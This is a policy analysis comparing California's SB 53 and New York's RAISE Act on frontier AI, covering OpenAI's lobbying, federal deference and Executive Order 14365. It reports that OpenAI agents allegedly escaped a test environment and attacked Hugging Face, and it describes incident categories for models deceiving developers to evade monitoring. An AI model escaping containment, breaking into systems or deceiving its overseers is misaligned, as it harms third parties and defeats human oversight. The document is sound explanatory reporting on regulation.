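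The legislature did not say how strict a framework must be. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis of the bill, calls this a "very light-touch approach". A developer could in principle publish a weak framework and follow it. But a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, so promises that companies used to make voluntarily are now enforceable as long as they stay in the framework.

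SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet these requirements by putting the information in a system card, the technical document that many labs already release with a model. Large developers must separately send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

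Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), or tampering with or theft of them, if it results in death or injury;
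- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects employees who work on such risks if they report a danger or a violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that ignored its few duties would face no fine under these provisions.

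### Anthropic's support

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company wrote that frontier safety is "ideally addressed at the federal level instead of a patchwork of state regulations", but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Anthropic thus preferred a single national rule but rejected the idea that states should wait for one. Amodei had made the same argument against the moratorium in June.

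Anthropic also wrote in the letter that the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having adopted similar approaches. If so, the law added little work for the few companies it mainly covers. Anthropic is not neutral, because a developer that already publishes a detailed framework gains when its rivals have to publish one too. It was fairly open about this, arguing that without the law, competition might tempt labs to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, whereas the bill would create "a level playing field".

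The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups refused to support the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They argued that the revenue threshold would miss a small developer with a dangerous model, that a $1 million fine was excessive for a paperwork error, and that companies should get at least 60 days to correct a violation. None of the objections the committee quoted concerned other states' laws.

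### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI made the patchwork argument in Lehane (2025), *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom dated 11 August. The letter did not name SB 53, which was then before the Assembly. Lehane asked California to consider frontier model developers compliant with state requirements if they sign "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU Code of Practice, or if they enter a safety-oriented agreement with a relevant federal agency.

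OpenAI expected to qualify both ways. It had announced the week before that it intended to sign the European code, and it had committed to working with CAISI to evaluate its models' national security capabilities. The second half of the request resembled Lehane's March proposal to the White House, except that he was now asking the state to grant the relief.

The next day OpenAI (2025) published a post that presented the letter as a way to avoid "a patchwork of state rules". OpenAI suggested that America would have struggled to win the space race if state-by-state regulation had hampered California's aerospace industry. In the letter, Lehane also warned that California might create a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to the state's environmental review law, which the post blamed for making it much harder to build housing.

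Lehane weakened his own case for urgency when he wrote that the European code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". If the requirements are similar, most of the overlap is duplication that adds little extra work for companies. Similar rules make it easier for one government to accept another's, but they also reduce the burden on companies if neither does.

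Lehane also repeated OpenAI's stronger argument, that national bodies have expertise a state lacks. That expertise is a good reason for California to want developers to work with CAISI, but a developer can let CAISI test a model and still publish its framework in California.

### The European code

The EU AI Act is binding law. Since 2 August 2025, nine days before Lehane's letter, it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", secure the models and report serious incidents. By default, the Act treats a model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

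The Act states these duties in general terms. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, details how a developer can meet them. Of its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, only the last covers the kind of risk SB 53 addresses. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a developer that signs and follows it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has the same legal duties but must show compliance in some other way.

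In Europe, signing the Code does not discharge any duty. The law applies whether or not a company signs, and regulators can still ask whether a signatory has done what it promised. On the plain wording of Lehane's request, the signature alone would have been enough for California. A company could have signed the Code, ignored it, and remained compliant under state law, leaving California's attorney general with nothing to enforce. European regulators might have acted, though their power to fine developers under these rules was still a year away when Lehane wrote.

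An agreement with a federal agency would have been an even weaker substitute. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, and Lehane described OpenAI's as covering national security capabilities. Such an agreement need not require a company to publish a framework, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. Lehane also didn't define a "safety-oriented" agreement, so a developer and a friendly agency could have decided between themselves how much the developer had to do to avoid state law.

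The letter can be read more mildly, because Lehane suggested "integrating the provisions" of the Code and of CAISI agreements into any compliance pathway. That could mean developers would actually have to follow those provisions, which a state could reasonably accept. The state would need a way to check whether developers had followed a European document, and a penalty for those that hadn't. California's legislature solved much the same problem for federal standards a few weeks later.

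### The federal route for incident reports

SB 53's deference provision is in section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, subdivisions (h) to (j). It works in stages.

Under subdivision (h), the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document only if it contains standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, so a general federal rule on reporting data breaches would probably not qualify, even with a very short deadline. The designated document does not have to require that any reports go to California.

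Subdivision (i) lets a developer use the designated federal standard by declaring its intent to the Office. The developer then counts as complying with California's incident-reporting section to the extent it meets that standard. If it fails to meet the standard, it violates California law. A developer can withdraw its declaration and go back to reporting to the state.

Subdivision (j) requires the Office to revoke the designation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions. For instance, if a new administration lengthened the federal deadline to six months, developers would have to report to California again.

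Suppose CAISI published voluntary guidance that asked developers to report incidents to it within 72 hours and otherwise matched California's rules. The Office designates the guidance, and a developer declares that it will use it. If the developer then reports an incident to CAISI on the second day, it does not have to report it to California. If it reports on the fifth day, it violates California law because it missed the deadline in the federal standard it chose, even though the guidance is voluntary under federal law and California's own deadline is 15 days.

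SB 53's deference to federal rules addresses the objection to OpenAI's proposal. A developer may choose to follow a voluntary federal standard, but the standard then becomes binding and the attorney general can enforce it. Lehane's proposal, as worded, would have rewarded developers just for promising to follow a standard.

California may also never see a report that a developer files only with a federal agency. From January 2027, the Office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and those reported only to a federal agency could be missing from it. The legislature evidently considered this an acceptable tradeoff for sparing developers a second report.

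Bommasani and colleagues had not settled who should judge whether a federal standard is comparable, and the legislature gave the job to a state agency. The word "may" means that the Office does not have to designate a standard even if it meets every condition. Supporters of a federal ceiling will object to a state emergency office judging federal rules, but Congress can still preempt the whole law. Because Congress has set no safety duties for frontier developers, the Office could for now designate only a regulation or guidance document from a federal agency.

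SB 53 defers to federal rules only on incident reporting. The duties to publish a framework, release transparency reports and send summaries about internal use are in a different section, and the whistleblower rules are in the Labor Code. Those duties are "cumulative" with duties under other laws, as SB 1047's would have been, so meeting an identical federal duty would not satisfy them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the provision as if a federal law could substitute for the whole bill, which the text does not support.

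SB 53's deference provision covers only incident reporting, where differing rules are most likely to cause trouble. A developer can post one framework to satisfy two governments, but incident reports are harder to combine, and a company has to sort out the differences during an emergency. The committee hoped the provision might lay the groundwork for a national reporting standard. New York and Illinois later adopted deference provisions of their own.

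SB 53 has no equivalent route for European rules, so neither signing nor following the Code of Practice counts as compliance with a California duty. European standards affect a developer's conduct under SB 53 only through its framework, which must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer that follows the Code can say so there, and it can reuse what it wrote for Europe if the document covers California's ten topics. Reporting an incident to European regulators does not excuse a developer from reporting it to California.

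### Definitions, contracts and local rules

Section 22757.14(b) requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider the thresholds in international standards and in federal law, regulations and guidance. It must also align its recommendation with any definition in a federal law or regulation, to the extent consistent with the act's purposes.

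If Congress set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^27 operations, the department would have to recommend the same figure unless it concluded that the higher threshold would let dangerous models escape the law. It has to consider Europe's threshold of 10^25 but doesn't have to recommend it. In both cases, the department can only recommend a change, which the legislature would have to enact. Still, definitions are one of the areas where CSIS found real divergence between state bills, so the instruction to follow federal definitions addresses an actual inconsistency.

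SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body (section 5(d)), or to the extent that federal law preempts it (section 5(e)). Wiener had put similar clauses in SB 1047.

A new provision, Section 5(f), preempts any rule that a California city, county or other local agency adopted on or after 1 January 2025 specifically about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered, therefore cannot pass its own frontier safety ordinance.

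California's legislators accepted the patchwork argument when it applied to their own cities. This was consistent with opposing the federal moratorium, because SB 53 created a state rule in place of the local ones it displaced, whereas the moratorium would have displaced state rules without replacing them. The legislators held that a higher level of government may displace lower-level rules once it has made its own, which is also roughly what Wiener and Anthropic thought about Congress.

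### What changed over the summer

The federal route and the ban on local rules were both added late. Neither appears in the version of the bill in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an earlier analysis dated 16 July. The table compares that version, including the amendments Wiener accepted in committee, with the law Newsom signed.

| Provision | July 2025, with committee amendments | Enacted law |
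|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property loss | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
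| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Acceptance of federal reporting standards | None | Allowed after designation |
| Local rules on frontier developers | Not addressed | Preempted |

OpenAI's letter arrived between the two versions and may have prompted the federal route, but the timing doesn't prove it. The legislature could have taken the idea from the working group, which had recommended in June that the state keep a path open for federal action. The trade groups had also suggested in July that the bill anticipate national or international benchmarks for judging what models can do. OpenAI got federal recognition for only one duty and no recognition of the European code.

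In his signing message, Newsom wrote of aligning California's rules in general with national standards, but the act provides a mechanism for this only for incident reports, so aligning its other duties would take a new bill. The Future of Privacy Forum quotes his argument that California should help shape AI policy elsewhere, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". Like Anthropic, he thought a federal law might one day replace California's but saw no reason to wait for it.

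The cuts to SB 53 reduced the patchwork problem, mainly because Wiener dropped the audit requirement. But he also narrowed the list of reportable incidents, and within a year OpenAI had an incident that tested the new wording.

### OpenAI's change of position

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later.

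It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report this intrusion. An intrusion that injures nobody falls outside the loss-of-control category, and it counts as a catastrophe only if it does more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would have had to report it if the agents had deceived the company to get around its monitoring in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk, but whether they did is debatable. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required a report if loss of control caused property loss, including loss of intangible property.

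Another weakness is that the 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report it.

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap, although it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company said in a LinkedIn post that SB 53 should require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

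The request makes sense on safety grounds, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's letter of August 2025. A monitoring duty that existed only in California would add a new difference between state laws, at OpenAI's own request. The company may have given up on Congress or hoped that other states would copy California. Either way, it evidently thought this rule was worth having even if only one state adopted it.

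Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, suggested a less flattering motive to Quiroz-Gutierrez, saying that monitoring rules could protect established companies from newer ones. He accepted that the rules might still be needed. Monitoring is expensive, and OpenAI had said that its own new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Kimura's worry applies only if the state extends the duty to smaller developers. SB 53's main duties now begin at $500 million in revenue, and a company of that size can afford a monitoring team.

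### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also says it has published detailed reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

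The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and its law on public nuisance, which covers activities that endanger the community, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, because the unfair competition law prohibits "unlawful" business acts and so lets the state pursue breaches of other statutes. Two of Bonta's allegations also resemble SB 53 violations: that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and that it made misleading statements about safety. OpenAI had already publicly rejected a watchdog's accusation that it had violated SB 53 in February, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

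The remedies may help explain Bonta's choice. Under SB 53, he could seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In this suit, Boone reports, he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

The suit also complicates the patchwork argument. California did not need a frontier AI law to bring it, and other states have consumer protection and nuisance laws too. At least eight of them were already suing OpenAI over harm its chatbot had allegedly done to users. If Congress preempted only state frontier AI laws, it could leave these suits untouched. These general laws have no computing threshold, list of reportable incidents or provision for deferring to a federal standard, so a developer can find it much harder to know in advance what they require than what SB 53 requires.

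## New York's RAISE Act and its rewriting to match California

New York became the second state with a frontier AI law in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature had passed the bill in June, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The two bills differed on which companies to cover, which incidents a developer had to report, and whether the state could forbid the release of a model. Hochul signed only after legislative leaders agreed to replace most of their bill with California's wording. New York was the first test of the forecast that states will write different rules for frontier developers.

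### The bill of June 2025

The bill by Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, covered companies based on how much they spent on training. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Its duties applied to any "large developer" that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models.

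The bill also covered some models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A distilled model counted as a frontier model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million. This would have stopped a large developer from avoiding the rules by releasing a cheaper copy of its best model, but it would have done little about a company that only distilled a rival's model, because the bill's requirements would not have applied to that company until it had spent $100 million.

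Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and give state officials a nearly complete copy on request. It had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not deploy the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or from crimes a model committed without meaningful human involvement. "Deploy" covered some uses inside the company as well as public releases.

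Developers had to report a safety incident within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. Reportable incidents included theft of model weights, a critical failure of safety controls, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, as long as the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attorney general could seek court orders and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

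The original RAISE Act would have differed significantly from California's SB 53. A developer could have complied with both laws, but it would have had to apply two tests of who was covered, two definitions of grave harm and two lists of reportable incidents. It could not have used the stricter state's list of incidents for both.

### How chapter amendments work

When a New York governor signs a bill, it becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws. A chapter amendment is a second bill that changes the first, usually passed early the next year. The governor cannot reword a bill herself, but she can threaten to veto it unless legislative leaders promise to amend it. If the legislature broke this political promise, the original law would stand.

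The governor benefits from how bills are timed in New York. Legislative leaders could force her to act on their own schedule, but they usually wait for her office to ask for a bill (Adirondack Daily Enterprise, *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends*, 2025). The RAISE Act passed both houses on 12 June but reached her only in December (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). By then, California had a law she could copy.

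Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, a week after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* reports that she signed the version lawmakers had passed, on the understanding that they would amend it in the new year. In her approval memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". Lawmakers introduced the amendment in January and finished passing it on 11 March, and she signed it on 27 March.

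The original act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, and Counsel Stack's *§ 1424 — Scope* (2026) gives the date as 19 March. The amendment postponed this to 1 January 2027, but Hochul did not sign it until eight days after 19 March. New York therefore seems to have had a ban on unreasonably risky frontier models and penalties of up to $30 million for just over a week, apparently without consequence.

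### Who wanted California's wording

Hochul opened the negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She treated it as her best offer. Legislators at first refused it, but eventually accepted California's text as the base and won some changes. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, as in the June bill, instead of California's 15 days. They would also have to describe "in detail" in their frameworks how they handle risks, while California's law requires them to describe how they approach risks. A new state office would oversee the law.

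Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the technology industry had also pressed for changes. On the day of the signing, Tech:NYC, a trade group for the state's technology companies, welcomed the result and called alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" in the absence of federal action (Tech:NYC, 2025). This was a milder use of the patchwork argument than OpenAI's or Thierer's, because it accepted state laws as long as they matched.

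A company that dislikes differing rules has a reason to want New York and California to match, but not a reason to prefer California's version. The differences would also have disappeared if California had adopted New York's stricter bill. The trade group got rules that were both uniform and lighter, but mentioned only the uniformity in its statement.

Hochul's complaint about specificity had some merit. The June bill left terms such as "appropriate safeguards" and "unreasonable risk" for courts to interpret, while California's text lists ten topics a framework must cover. But the amended law is no more specific about how safe a model must be, because it lets the developer decide.

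The sponsors still claimed victory. Gounardes told City & State that technology and venture capital firms had been trying to write their own safety laws, and that New York had passed the strongest one in the country. Bores said they had shown that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety".

### The law as amended

The legislature repealed the entire original article and replaced it with one that borrowed heavily from California's SB 53. For example, the findings in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) include SB 53's phrase "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among AI's benefits for New Yorkers.

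The RAISE Act's definitions of frontier model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident now match California's in substance, as does its $500 million revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. The main duties also match: a published framework, transparency reports, quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

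New York also copied California's deference provision, which lets a developer report incidents under a designated federal standard instead of the state's own. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* says the mechanism mirrors California's. Unlike California, New York also requires a developer that takes the federal route to send the state a copy of each report when it sends the original to the federal agency, which is a useful addition.

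The two states could also disagree about which federal standards are good enough, because each compares them with its own rules. If a federal agency set a ten-day reporting deadline, California could accept it, but New York probably could not, because its own deadline is 72 hours. A provision meant to spare developers a second report would then work only in California.

### What New York gave up

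The most important provision removed from the RAISE Act was its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The amended law, like California's, relies on disclosure and on holding developers to their own frameworks. The amendments also removed the attorney general's express power to seek court orders under the act and state officials' right to see a nearly unredacted safety plan.

The change from training costs to revenue exempts some companies from the main duties. City & State points to start-ups that raise enormous sums from investors but earn little, and to Chinese developers, which generally have lower revenue. If such a company trains a frontier model, it must still publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the act's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The act also no longer covers distilled models as such, so a developer can distil a frontier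 model into one trained with less than 10^26 operations and release it outside the law.

Under New York's narrower list of incidents, a developer may not have to report a loss of control that injures nobody. The Hugging Face attack exposed the same gap in California's list. The June bill would probably have required a developer to report a similar attack, because the agents acted on their own in ways no user had requested.

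Cooley also mistakenly lists annual audits and whistleblower protections among the things the amendment removed. Both were in the bill that Gounardes introduced in March 2025, an earlier text of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), but legislators took them out before passing the bill in June. Hochul didn't restore either one in her negotiations, so her near-copy of SB 53 lacks that law's whistleblower protections.

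The rewrite did strengthen the law in a few places. It lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from at least 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and a catastrophe can now arise from a model evading its developer's control even if the model commits no crime. It also added transparency reports and the summaries on internal use. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* says the new framework is more prescriptive about governance and risk reduction than the safety protocol it replaced.

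### The differences that remain

The table classifies the main overlaps between the two laws. A duty that only one state imposes counts as divergence rather than conflict, because a developer can comply with it without breaking the other state's law.

| Subject | California | New York | Kind of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and transparency reports | Required | Required, with the framework "in detail" | Duplication |
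| Summaries of internal-use risk | To the Office of Emergency Services | To an office in the Department of Financial Services | Duplication |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Divergence |
| Reports made under a federal standard | No copy to the state | Copy to the state at the same time | Divergence |
| Registration, ownership disclosure and fees | None | Required of large developers | Divergence |
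| Frontier whistleblower rules | Included | None | Divergence |
| Power to add duties by regulation | No comparable power | Further reporting and publication rules | Possible future divergence |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Divergence in the penalty only |

The reporting deadlines differ less in emergencies, because New York copied California's 24-hour rule for incidents that put lives at imminent risk. For other incidents, New York's deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or, if earlier, when it learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so a company is less able to delay a report while it investigates.

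New York's most distinctive requirement is registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. It must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more. The state will publish a list of developers that have filed, without their contact details, but the act is unclear on whether the list will include ownership.

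The fee is unlikely to burden the developers that have to pay it. The act requires the department to divide its costs among large developers "in pro rata shares" but doesn't explain how to calculate them. If the office cost $10 million a year and five companies split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million, or 0.4% of revenue for a company just over the threshold. A developer that doesn't file can be fined $1,000 a day, on top of any other penalty under the act.

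New York's lack of special whistleblower rules creates no extra work for developers, but it may leave employees less protected. Unlike New York, California requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees in New York can still use the state's general whistleblower law, which protects private-sector workers who reasonably believe their employer is breaking the law or endangering public health or safety (Caffera, 2021, *New York expands protections for whistleblowers*).

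Higher penalties don't require a developer to do anything more, but they make mistakes more expensive. Because the duties overlap, a company that fails to follow its own framework could also owe penalties to both states for the same failure.

None of these differences is a conflict between New York and California. A conflict between New York's law and a federal contract is easier to imagine. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with such a contract. The RAISE Act had a similar clause when Gounardes introduced it, but the final version has none, so New York would still require a report that a defence contract forbade. A court might well put the federal interest first, but a one-sentence exemption in the act would have avoided the problem.

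### A unified benchmark or another state standard

Hochul said at the signing that the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", in a statement that Andrews quotes. The law firm Wiley acknowledged in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) that the amendment had brought the law closer to California's, but called some provisions "a marked departure" and concluded that New York had established "another unique state standard".

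Hochul is more accurate about the duties that take the most work. A developer can use essentially the same definitions in both states to decide whether it is covered, write its framework and recognise an incident. New York thus removed the disagreement over definitions that CSIS had found among state bills. Cooley concludes that companies can take a "harmonized compliance approach" as long as they allow for the remaining differences.

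Wiley is right that California's paperwork alone will not satisfy New York. A developer has to file with two agencies, register in one state, and meet the shorter deadline. But "unique" is a poor measure of the burden, because any difference in wording makes a law unique. Wiley's main example is the 72-hour deadline, and a developer that meets it also meets California's. "Unified" overstates the similarity, but it describes the compliance work better than "unique" does.

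The two laws could also diverge, because New York copied California's text without tying its own law to future changes in California's. If the California legislature updates its definitions or adds the monitoring duties that OpenAI has asked for, New York's law will stay the same until New York's legislature amends it.

New York's regulators can create new differences from California's law more quickly. The act lets the state office adopt regulations to carry out the law and consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as requiring developers to provide more information after an incident or copies of their frameworks. California gave its agency no comparable power.

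The RAISE Act is mixed evidence for the patchwork argument. It shows that states can remove most of the differences between their laws within months and without Congress. But this depended on a governor who wanted alignment and was willing to bargain over a veto. New York's legislators also gave up rules they had voted for in favour of California's, which is close to the "California effect" that R Street had complained about.

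### Preparations for January 2027

The state office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that it made its first full-time hire in September 2026. It opened registration on 10 November, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that developers including OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January 2027. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

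As of early December, DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any regulations. The main duties take effect without them, but developers cannot use a federal standard until DIGIT designates it by regulation.

The office could also reduce the effects of duplication. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The act allows New York to pass reports to other government bodies. Sharing reports would help officials in different states see the same information, but it would not by itself excuse a developer from filing in California, where the duty to report falls on the developer.

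Hochul has suggested going much further, saying in September that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", Spangler reports. A shutdown requirement was among the most disputed parts of SB 1047, and neither state's current law contains one. It would be hard to fit within DIGIT's power to add reporting and publication requirements, so Hochul would probably need new legislation.

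## The December 2025 executive order and the Commerce Clause argument

After Congress had twice declined to block state AI laws, President Trump tried to restrain them with powers the executive branch already had. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to sue states, withhold grants from them and look for federal rules that might override state laws. The order also relies on the claim that some state AI laws are unconstitutional because they regulate business in other states. If that is right, courts could strike those laws down without action by Congress.

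### What the order tells agencies to do

Trump's first reason for the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), was that separate state rules amount "by definition" to a patchwork of fifty regimes. This is an overstatement, because states that copy one another's laws, or pass none, don't create fifty regimes. California was then the only state with a frontier AI law. Trump also complained that state laws force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and he singled out Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination.

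The order gave the Justice Department 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and refer some of them to the task force. The list had to include laws that make models alter truthful outputs, and laws that may compel developers to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution. Frontier laws could be listed for the second reason, since they mostly require disclosure.

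A state on the list would lose access to part of the BEAD broadband fund, which Senator Cruz had tried to use for the same purpose that summer. The cutoff applies only to "non-deployment" money, which is for purposes other than building networks, and only as far as federal law allows. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state with an offending law could qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while it received the money.

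The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), an independent regulator, to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also independent, to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful outputs.

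Most of this has run late:

| Measure | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | In place by 9 January |
| List of onerous state laws | 11 March 2026 | Still unpublished in May |
| Notice on broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Missed the deadline |
| FTC policy statement | 11 March 2026 | Draft published in July |
| FCC proceeding | 90 days after the list appears | Depends on the list |
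| Proposal for legislation | None | Published in March |

Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) cites a CBS News report as its source for the creation of the task force. After the March deadline passed, Proskauer's *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers* noted that neither the list nor the broadband notice was public. In May, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by the lawyers Cooper and Weaver (2026), still described the list as pending.

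In the order's proposal for legislation, Trump exempted child safety, data centres and computing infrastructure, state governments' own purchase and use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined". Frontier safety is not among them. The exemptions limit only that proposal, so nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) overstates the exemption by describing child safety as exempt from the preemption effort in general.

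### Why an order cannot preempt state law

An executive order is an instruction to federal officials. Federal law overrides state law, but a president can displace a state statute only by using a power that Congress or the Constitution has given him. Congress has passed no statute that lets a president suspend state AI laws. As ZwillGen noted a week after Trump signed the order, those laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts. The order also, by its own terms, creates no legal rights against the government or anyone else, so a developer that ignored SB 53 could not use it as a defence.

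Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations, if Congress has given them authority over the subject. This is why the order relies on the FCC and the FTC, though neither clearly has the authority it would need.

The FTC's draft statement (2026) rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency would pursue companies that distort their systems' outputs toward undisclosed objectives instead of giving users what they ask for or reasonably expect. The FTC argues that Colorado's law appears to coerce companies into distorting outputs this way, and that such a law is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with the federal scheme.

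The digital rights group EFF (2026) replied that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. The supposed conflict also looks avoidable. If the deception lies in hiding the objective, a company could probably comply with both state and federal law by telling users how the state law had shaped its model's answers. In any case, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to change their models' outputs, so the FTC's theory does not apply to them.

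An FCC standard on reporting and disclosure would matter much more to frontier developers. But Congress set up the FCC to regulate communications such as telephone and broadcasting, and has never told it to regulate AI models. If the FCC did adopt an incident-reporting rule at least as strict as California's, SB 53's deference provision would let the state accept it, and developers could then report under the federal rule alone. If the rule were weaker, the FCC would have to argue that it overrides California's duties because they conflict with it. Developers could usually comply with both, so the agency would probably need to show that the state duties obstruct some purpose Congress had given it.

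### Whether the government has targeted frontier laws

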